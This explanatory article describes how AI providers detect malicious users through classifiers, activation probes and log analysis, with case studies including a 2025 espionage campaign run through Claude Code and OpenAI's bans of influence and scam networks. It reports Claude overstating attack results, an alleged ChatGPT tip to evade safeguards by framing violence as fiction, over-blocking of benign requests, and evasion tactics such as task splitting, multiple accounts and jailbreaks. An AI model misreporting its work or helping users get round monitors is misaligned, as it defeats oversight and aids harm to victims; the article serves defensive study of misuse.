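# Monitoring deployed AI systems for malicious users through logs, audits and interpretability tools

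## How a provider watches for malicious users

Monitoring for malicious users means checking the traffic to a deployed AI model for people who want to do harm with it, and then blocking, restricting or reporting them. The provider, the company that runs the model and serves it to users, does most of this work because every prompt and reply passes through its computers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, broke up between December 2025 and August 2026. They included cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance of dissidents, scams, and work on biological and conventional weapons.

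Providers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals fail when a user finds a jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets the model to help anyway. Monitoring is meant to catch the misuse that refusals don't prevent. A monitor is any automated system that scores traffic for signs of misuse. It flags an exchange (a prompt and its reply), a session or a whole account when the score indicates a need for action or review.

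### The path of a request

Before a user types anything, the provider can see the account's registration details and payment method, the network address, and sometimes proof of identity. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to the security company Okta. But many requests come from another company's product that uses the model through a programming interface (API), so the provider knows the company but not the person typing. An OpenAI developer guide recommends, but does not require, that these companies attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole business.

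Next, the provider can read the full prompt and any attached material. At this stage it can run classifiers, which are models that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each to detect a different kind of violation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer.

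The provider can also observe the model's internal calculations, which the user never sees, while the model works on its reply. OpenAI began using these with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a monitor that follows the calculations in higher-risk uses. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

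The provider can examine the finished text of a model's reply. With an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, the provider can also see each command before it runs and the result that comes back. OpenAI scans all conversations in two steps, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model it released that September. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then reasons about where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This arrangement is called a cascade, because a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more.

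After an exchange, the provider usually keeps a log of the prompts, replies, tool calls, account details and times for a limited period. The log shows repetition and timing across exchanges, which a single exchange cannot show. For its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft looks at how often and how severely a customer's prompts and replies trigger its content classifiers, and authorised employees may then examine the flagged material. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for the Gemini API, staff may review a project that keeps showing suspicious activity. Google can then email the customer, limit or suspend access and, as a last resort, close the account. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

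None of this shows the provider what a user does with a reply after copying it elsewhere.

### Three speeds of monitoring

Blocking happens within seconds, during the reply. A successful block stops harmful text before it reaches the user, or an agent's command before it runs. But blocking decisions rely on the least evidence, often one exchange and a little of what came before it.

Session flagging happens while a conversation, an agent's task or a run of activity on one account is still going on. A flag is early enough if it comes before the user has collected enough help to finish the job. OpenAI's planning assumes there will be time for this, because it expects that a would-be biological attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting and that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If so, a monitor can miss several exchanges and still interrupt the work.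 Accounts that cross a risk threshold get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that for higher-risk accounts the company makes the model refuse more and gives the monitors more context.

According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a customer whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. A week is early in a laboratory project that takes months, but an agent can complete an intrusion in an afternoon, well before the customer loses access.

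Log analysis covers activity from the past hours, weeks or months, so some of the harm may already have happened. Detection is early if it comes before the operation reaches its next victims, or before the same people return under other names. One method is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to find problems at the account level. Anthropic uses it for behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as automated propaganda. When Anthropic applied the method to computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it had people review the flagged users before taking action against them.

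Log analysis also improves the faster monitors. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators who ban the accounts behind an operation and then use their findings to change classifiers and policies. Even when a discovery comes too late to protect one victim, it can be used to block later users who try the same thing.

### Ways of evading the monitors

A malicious user may claim a legitimate purpose, such as an authorised security test, and one exchange rarely shows whether the claim is true. Writing about its cybersecurity classifiers in July 2026, Anthropic pointed out that professionals also break into systems and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for their work, and that the difference lies in who is doing it and with whose permission. Blocking can still work if the provider ignores the stated purpose and withholds the dangerous capability from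 everyone it has not vetted. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, which somewhat hindered honest security workers. Session flagging works better for milder requests, because later prompts and tool calls may contradict the user's claim.

Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts defeats any monitor that judges each part alone. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. A session monitor can connect the parts if they fall within one session and it keeps enough context. Connecting parts that are weeks apart requires log analysis.

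People who spread their activity across many accounts leave only a short record on each and lose little when one is banned. Identity checks make new accounts harder to open, but a provider needs logs to find connections between existing ones. Anthropic compares spikes in account activity with typical usage and checks its own records against outside reports. Some users also hide their location. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes covert accounts that connected through US proxies, intermediary computers that conceal a user's origin. Okta notes that resellers of model access can also hide a customer's origin when they do not pass on the customer's true network address.

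Spreading work over several providers is the hardest of these for one company to detect, whether its monitoring is fast or slow, because each provider holds only part of the record. Okta describes resellers whose gateways connect to many companies' models, which keeps their service running when one provider shuts their accounts. A company can recover its own part of the record through log analysis, but seeing the rest depends on providers sharing what they find.

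Jailbreaks are a problem for all of these, because some work against the monitors as well as the model's refusals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds and found broadly reusable cybersecurity jailbreaks in every one, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and exact policy wording, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to close the reported gaps before launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones. For Astra, four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, although OpenAI's own searches found new ones that it then had to fix. Blocking probably makes misuse slower and harder but not impossible, so providers also need the slower monitors to catch what gets through.

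### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a word or smaller. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, on the way to choosing the next token. These numbers are the model's activations. They carry information about the text, and a small classifier can learn which patterns tend to go with harmful requests. Such a classifier is an activation probe. The simplest kind is

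score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations for one token at one layer, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation, learned from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The number b shifts this total up or down, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

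Suppose x had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. Then w·x is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, adding b gives 1, and the score is about 0.73. This raises a flag if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people.

Probes need little extra computation because they use what the model has already computed. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a probe can score every token as the model generates it and raise a flag mid-reply, while a monitor that reads text can be precise but adds computation and delay each time it runs. However, activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. Google's probes for cyberattack requests apply the same basic idea with more elaborate formulas.

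A detector that scores well in testing may still not make a usable alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a detector that had an AUC of 0.998 but may not have been identifying malicious content. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one.) It may have learned some other difference between the two sets of examples. The paper also treats the unit of the alarm as something to check separately, which matters because a small error rate per token can produce a much larger one per conversation. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and one such token is enough to flag a conversation. If the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 2,000 tokens has about a 2% chance of being flagged.

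### Errors, and the problem of rare events

Three measures describe how well a monitor does:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.

Precision depends on both the monitor and how rare the harm is, and malicious use is rare. If a provider has 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are malicious, a monitor with 90% recall catches 90. With a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in a thousand flags is correct. The table shows how better arrangements would handle the same day's traffic.

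| Arrangement | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 90 | about 100,000 | about 0.09% |
| 90% recall, 0.05% false-positive rate | 90 | about 5,000 | about 1.8% |
| The 0.05% monitor, then a second reviewer | about 86 | about 50 | about 63% |

The second reviewer in the last row, a person or a stronger model, keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. This lowers recall for the whole chain slightly, to 85.5%.

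The numbers are invented, but real rates can be of similar size. Before release, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, would break its harassment policy. This is a rate of bad replies, and malicious users are presumably rarer.

How much a false flag matters depends on what happens next. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) argues for probes as a first filter partly because a false alarm there only uses the computation needed for a second look. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in its review of earlier research, says such a cascade can keep most of a language-model classifier's performance with little more computation than the probe uses. A false flag that blocks the reply affects the user directly. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set its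 classifiers to stop many requests that were probably benign, a "safety margin" meant to let fewer harmful ones through. A writer for Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* set off the safeguards by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" False alarms also wear out reviewers. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* guide says that systems that look for unusual usage often have false-positive rates of 20 to 40%.

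The 63% precision in the table depends on the second reviewer's errors being independent of the first monitor's. They may well not be, because the reviewer may misjudge a harmless conversation for the same reason the monitor did. If the reviewer kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, precision would be about 8%.

Two checks can also miss the same cases. On a deliberately hard test set for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's monitoring had 74.9% recall on cybersecurity prompts, 79.8% on the replies and 80.6% overall. If "overall" means that at least one check caught the case, recall would have been about 95% had the checks missed cases independently. In biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on replies and 94.8% overall, so combining the checks helped more there.

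A second review helps most when it uses evidence the first one lacked. Anthropic found this with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which flagged some harmless discussions of current events. Hierarchical summarisation analysed several flagged conversations together and, with that extra context, correctly identified the harmless ones.

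## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run code on its own, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

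The attackers had written a program that ran many copies of Claude as a team. After an operator entered the name of a target, the program divided the attack into small technical jobs, passed them to the copies and used the results to choose the next jobs. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of this work. According to Anthropic's shorter post of the same title, people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve a break-in or decide what to steal.

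In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in through it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude then spent another two to six hours taking data from a database, which took the operator 5 to 20 minutes. At that pace, a reviewer who reads a flagged conversation the next morning is too late to stop either stage.

### From first misuse to notification

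The November report doesn't give a date for the first misuse. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress a month later. His written statement said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Since detection came in mid-September, the confirmed activity began around the start of September or later.

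| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| No date published | The attackers build their framework and get access to Claude accounts |
| About 1 September 2025 at the earliest | First offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm |
| Mid-September | An automated system raises a flag, and Anthropic's staff start investigating |
| The next ten days | Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them, notifies affected organisations and works with the authorities |
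| 13 November | Anthropic publishes its report |
| 17 December | Graham testifies |

Neither the report nor Graham's testimony gives the date when the attackers opened their accounts or the length of time they practised on Claude before the first attack that Anthropic could confirm. They also don't date the successful intrusions, so some may have happened after the first flag, while investigators were still finding accounts. Anthropic gives only a ten-day period for all the bans and notifications, so a breached organisation might have been notified on the first day or the last.

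Monitoring ended the attackers' use of Claude, at least through the accounts Anthropic found, but only after they had breached some organisations. It is unclear how many other break-ins it prevented, because most attempts failed and Anthropic doesn't separate those that the bans cut short from those that the targets' own defences stopped.

### Why single requests looked legitimate

The attackers claimed to work for a security firm testing a client's defences, and they asked for one small job at a time. Such a test normally includes scanning a network, checking whether a password still works and writing code to prove that a flaw is real. The attackers also relied mostly on open-source tools that real testers use.

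Even the full record of one account might not have exposed the attackers. Graham told Congress that they used a network of many accounts, each with its own copies of Claude carrying out parts of the attacks on different targets. They also routed their traffic through their own network to hide its origin.

Records of whole sessions, unlike shorter ones, showed tasks following the order of a break-in, from mapping the target to extracting its data. Claude also kept notes that let the attackers resume days later. At the busiest times, the accounts sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude received far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic took as evidence that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a reader.

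Some of these signs are weak on their own, because legitimate coding agents also send requests faster than anyone can type, and authorised testers also move from scanning to breaking in. But an authorised tester is unlikely to have permission from 30 unrelated companies and governments at once. A provider has to connect the accounts to notice that. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations, for this kind of search.

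### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic describes its threat investigations as six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Detection began with an automated tool in this case, though it can also begin with a member of the enforcement team, an outside partner or public information. Graham said that Anthropic uses classifiers for cyberattacks alongside YARA rules, which are patterns that security analysts write to recognise known malicious files or text. One of Anthropic's systems triggered an immediate human investigation, according to Graham, who did not say which one. Anthropic credits the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", which suggests that the flag depended on accumulated activity rather than one obviously harmful request.

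The investigators then had to work out which accounts belonged to the operation, whom it had attacked and which attacks had worked. There was so much data that they used Claude extensively to analyse it. They couldn't take the logs at face value, because Claude had often overstated its results during the attacks, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check Claude's claims by hand, and the investigators presumably had the same problem when they tried to establish which organisations the attackers had breached.

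Anthropic based its attribution on technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their location, and on their choice of targets, which matched known Chinese interests. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, added from the usage logs that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to fake, but Klein said there was other evidence that Anthropic could not reveal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could have built something in-house, and suspected that they wanted people to notice.

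Anthropic banned each account as it identified it, before the investigation was complete. Waiting might have given investigators a fuller picture, but it would have left the attackers with working accounts. The bans could not undo the intrusions. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account through which the attackers could return, and Anthropic found signs that they had handed their access to other teams. Someone still had to remove the intruders from the victim's systems, so the notification probably mattered more than the ban to an organisation already breached.

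Anthropic improved its cyberattack classifiers and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also started work on better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. The report has no recall or false-positive figures for any of these, so it is hard to tell how much sooner they would catch a similar campaign. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers and extend its activation probes to more kinds of high-risk behaviour.

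Anthropic shared technical traces of the attack with partners, including other AI companies that have agreed to exchange threat information with it. This matters because the attackers could have switched their framework to another company's model after losing their Claude accounts.

### Criticism of the evidence

Reports on cyberattacks usually include indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticises Anthropic for leaving them out of its report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that the techniques in the report were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* notes that Anthropic did not name any of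 the attackers' tools. It contrasts this with an October 2025 report in which the security firm Volexity published indicators for suspected Chinese hackers who used language models.

Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing its indicators privately and didn't want to give them to the general public. This partly answers the complaint, because companies with a sharing agreement could search for the attackers, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened. The two-week figure for detection also relies on Anthropic's account, although Graham gave it under oath. Anthropic published more in its September 2026 threat report, which listed network addresses and domains for several operations.

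Other critics doubted how autonomous the attacks had been. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but said defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. Klein agreed that the operation was "not fully automatic". People built the framework, which was the hardest part. The estimate of 80 to 90% seems to cover only the attacks, not this preparation. Klein still thought the same attacks would have needed a team of about ten people without AI.

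Anthropic first wrote in its post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second during the attack. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, which is a much lower rate but still too fast for a person.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic may well benefit from such rules, but LeCun questioned its motive without identifying anything false in its account of the attack.

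### Criminals and hacktivists in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. One reason is that attackers can now download public frameworks that do much of the same job instead of building their own, which removes a good deal of what Klein had called the hardest part.

Several of the criminals appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Another attack went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

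A separate Russian-speaking criminal operation first attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, then attacked about 30 companies in the AI industry in four days. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed.

In the hacktivist case, a single French speaker targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics in spring 2026, including parties, news outlets and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of them. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, some containing people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform alone. The hacktivist also used Claude to build a search engine for people linked to the targeted political movement, and published it on the dark web.

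These cases show that criminals and lone activists can now run attacks of this kind. They can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they are not typical misuse. The study of 832 banned accounts is somewhat broader evidence. Anthropic concluded from it that high-risk attackers are no longer distinguished from low-risk ones by technical skill, but by how well they organise the AI's work.

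### How the 2026 cases came to light

In the September report, Anthropic says little about how it caught the hackers. For instance, it states that it detected and banned accounts linked to the ShinyHunters affiliates, but not what first alerted it or how long that took.

Some of the attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An API key is a code that gives a customer's software access to Claude. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used one for about three weeks. Both periods are longer than the two weeks in the 2025 case, though Anthropic may have noticed something before either ended. Stolen keys make an attacker harder to find because the attacker's traffic mixes with that of the legitimate owner, whose account has a normal history and may have passed every identity check. Banning the account would also cut off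 an innocent customer.

Anthropic is more forthcoming about other kinds of misuse. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A warning from OpenAI about people who kept returning to OpenAI's service led it to a network posting fake grassroots comments about Kenyan politics. Through its internal detection, Anthropic found a company in Istanbul that was using Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. A provider has more time to stop propaganda than hacking, because it may see the planning and writing before anything reaches the public. Anthropic stopped several of these operations before they had built an audience.

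In May 2026 a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and better evade immunity. The classifier stopped every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic's staff still investigated because the work was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The classifier alone would not have revealed this larger operation.

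The year after the espionage campaign, an Iranian user who was developing malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over smaller sessions, much as the espionage group had done.

Bans did not always last, either. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the biology platform at the end of its investigation in May. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using new identities to continue developing the platform. The developers also changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' models, which were less likely to refuse them.

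## OpenAI's investigations of banned accounts

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also publishes reports about people it has banned. Its 2026 reports mostly cover propaganda and fraud, where individual requests can look even more innocent than those in the espionage campaign. A request for a few short comments on a news story, or for a flirtatious message in Indonesian, contains little that would lead a classifier to block it. OpenAI's investigators therefore look at what a user does over a longer period and at where the resulting text appears.

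OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user connected with Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. A reviewer who saw only the tweets could not have told which would reach a large audience, or that all six accounts drew on the same source.

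### From a lead to a ban

An investigation can start with an automated flag from a classifier, a reasoning model, a blocklist or hash matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known harmful ones. OpenAI says trained staff then read the flagged conversation alongside the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal the ban.

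Other leads come from outside the company or from public posts. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles about African politics for news sites under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts. The posts led investigators to a supposed institute in Israel with a website full of copied academic work and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and rated Russia favorably.

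The investigators then have to establish which accounts belong together. In one case from the February report, people in several countries were using ChatGPT to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. One user prompted in English from Pakistan, and the others mostly prompted in Russian. But they all generated text in Argentinian Spanish, and it appeared on the same Facebook pages, which were registered within two days of each other. Sometimes different ChatGPT accounts wrote the comments under the same post. The user in Pakistan also asked ChatGPT for help with a set of instructions on running the operation, and a Russian speaker asked it to translate another set, apparently for a colleague of that user.

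Weaker clues help with attribution. OpenAI noticed that people who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China and kept mainland office hours. They also used virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location, but many honest people do too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reports that an X account in a new Chinese operation had posted the same images as accounts from an older one. OpenAI considered this suggestive but not enough to prove that the two operations were connected.

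OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its February and June 2026 reports don't update this total. The reports from February, June, August and October 2026 together describe 12 more cases, so the count is probably above 50 if each case is a network.

### A Chinese official's status reports

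One of the February cases concerns a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. One of the plan's six parts was to pose as foreign residents and send Japanese politicians complaints about Takaichi from fake email accounts. ChatGPT refused to advise on any part of the plan.

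At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. It described a campaign that had followed most of the plan, except the part about Inner Mongolia. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The user also had ChatGPT edit other reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. These reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, including forging documents, impersonating US immigration officials and filing false complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts closed. According to one report, 300 people in the user's province worked on these operations. Others referred to similar teams elsewhere in China.

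Officials have reasons to exaggerate when they report their work to superiors, so OpenAI's investigators checked the user's claims. They found an unusual Japanese hashtag the user had mentioned, meaning "right-wing symbiont", next to cartoons of Takaichi on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October. The user had also described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported on such obituaries in 2023, and the investigators found an X account from that time in the name of Jie's funeral committee. In another prompt, the user described a website that published dissidents' personal details under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". In May 2024, OpenAI had connected a site with that name in its logo to a Chinese propaganda network.

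The rare hashtag and the website's name are hard to explain as coincidences. But the evidence doesn't prove that the user's colleagues ran every operation in the reports, and OpenAI said it couldn't confirm all of the claims.

The campaign against Takaichi was already public when the user wrote about it, and some of the other operations were two years old, so OpenAI caught them late. Most seem to have had little effect online, though. The most popular of the cartoons on Pixiv had 108 views. By the user's count, the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them had over 300 shares or comments. The harassment of dissidents may have done more damage. The user claimed that some had become less active or given up, and one the user named as a target did have a restricted X account.

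OpenAI did not say what first drew its attention to the account or when it imposed the ban. The account still worked about two weeks after the refusal. An earlier ban would probably not have stopped the campaign, which didn't depend on ChatGPT. OpenAI would also have missed at least the report on the campaign's progress.

Paperwork also exposed the Russian operation in OpenAI's latest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026). The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT chiefly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to write the propaganda itself. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian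 influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, had produced much of the centre's published research. A monitor that looked only for propaganda would therefore have found little. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far propaganda spreads, the highest level of any operation it had disrupted.

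### A romance scam in Cambodia

The February report also covers a scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait", which very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one customer that used its models through the API.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for an invented dating and escort service and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT took over much of the conversation, and a "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks, such as supporting a chosen woman in a competition. The payments grew until the scammers judged that he had no more to give and blocked him.

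Each piece of this could pass for ordinary marketing, translation or customer service, but the logs were much less ambiguous once investigators read them together. The scammers asked ChatGPT for daily reports that listed each victim, the assigned staff and a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

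OpenAI had less outside evidence here than in the Chinese case. The operation matched public reporting on Chinese-led scam centres in Cambodia, but its size is hard to judge from that. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month and earning thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify either figure. The FBI and at least one real law firm had issued public warnings about another Cambodian scam in the same report, in which the scammers posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money.

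OpenAI mentions no refusals in the Date Bait case. ChatGPT wrote the advertisements, translated the manipulative messages and made pictures of the fake receptionists. The scam was already fully running, with separate departments and performance tracking, when OpenAI banned the accounts. The scammers could no longer use those accounts for writing and translation, but OpenAI did not report what happened to them or to the people they were still talking to on Telegram.

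### What bans and reports leave out

The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report were already preparing for bans on other platforms. OpenAI found work reports in which they planned backup Facebook accounts and ways to keep Facebook from linking the accounts. Public exposure may achieve little. OpenAI publicly identified the website with the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" logo in 2024, but in 2025 a Chinese official was still describing it to ChatGPT as part of a continuing effort.

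Users can also move between providers, as the operator of the biology platform did after Anthropic's ban. The writer of the African articles asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and later for changes to a picture that Gemini seemed to have made. Anyone can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, which leaves no provider with a log to search. The official in the Takaichi case described teams that did this with Chinese models.

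Some users try to hide that they used AI. Two groups in the February report removed ChatGPT's dashes from articles before publishing them, and one also asked for the style of a human journalist. This may fool readers or AI-detection software, but it works less well against OpenAI, which has the original text and can search for near matches. In one case, removing the dashes garbled a sentence in an article on a Ghanaian news site, but OpenAI still recognised the article. Thoroughly rewriting the text or translating it outside ChatGPT would make matching harder.

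The published cases don't show OpenAI's detection rate, because they include only the networks that it caught and chose to describe. Catching 40 networks would be a detection rate of 80% if there were 50 in total and 10% if there were 400, but the reports could look the same either way. OpenAI could roughly estimate the rate by checking what share of the networks reported to it by Meta and other partners it had already flagged. That estimate would be too high if OpenAI and its partners tend to find the same careless operators.

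### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

When a user spreads propaganda or commits fraud, OpenAI can ban the user and share what it knows with other companies. The decision is harder when a user may be about to kill someone, because a ban does nothing to prevent the killing.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school and died there by suicide. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026, Deutsche Welle, with AFP and AP) reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives the same account of the ban.

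Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that an automated system found the account and sent it to human reviewers. They banned it for breaking OpenAI's rules but saw no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not contact the police until after the shooting.

OpenAI banned the account it was watching, but its system for recognising banned users failed to detect that the shooter had also used a second ChatGPT account. The company discovered that account only when the shooter's name became public. O'Leary did not say when the shooter had opened it or what was in the conversations.

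The US magazine Mother Jones later alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine did not describe its sources. If the allegation is true, the model suggested a common method of evasion to the user.

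### The threshold for calling the police

1News (2026) reported that when OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, it referred users to the police if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI still applies this test, but it can now find such a risk even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria.

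OpenAI had made these changes over the months before the letter. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that OpenAI would also apply the new standards to old cases, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

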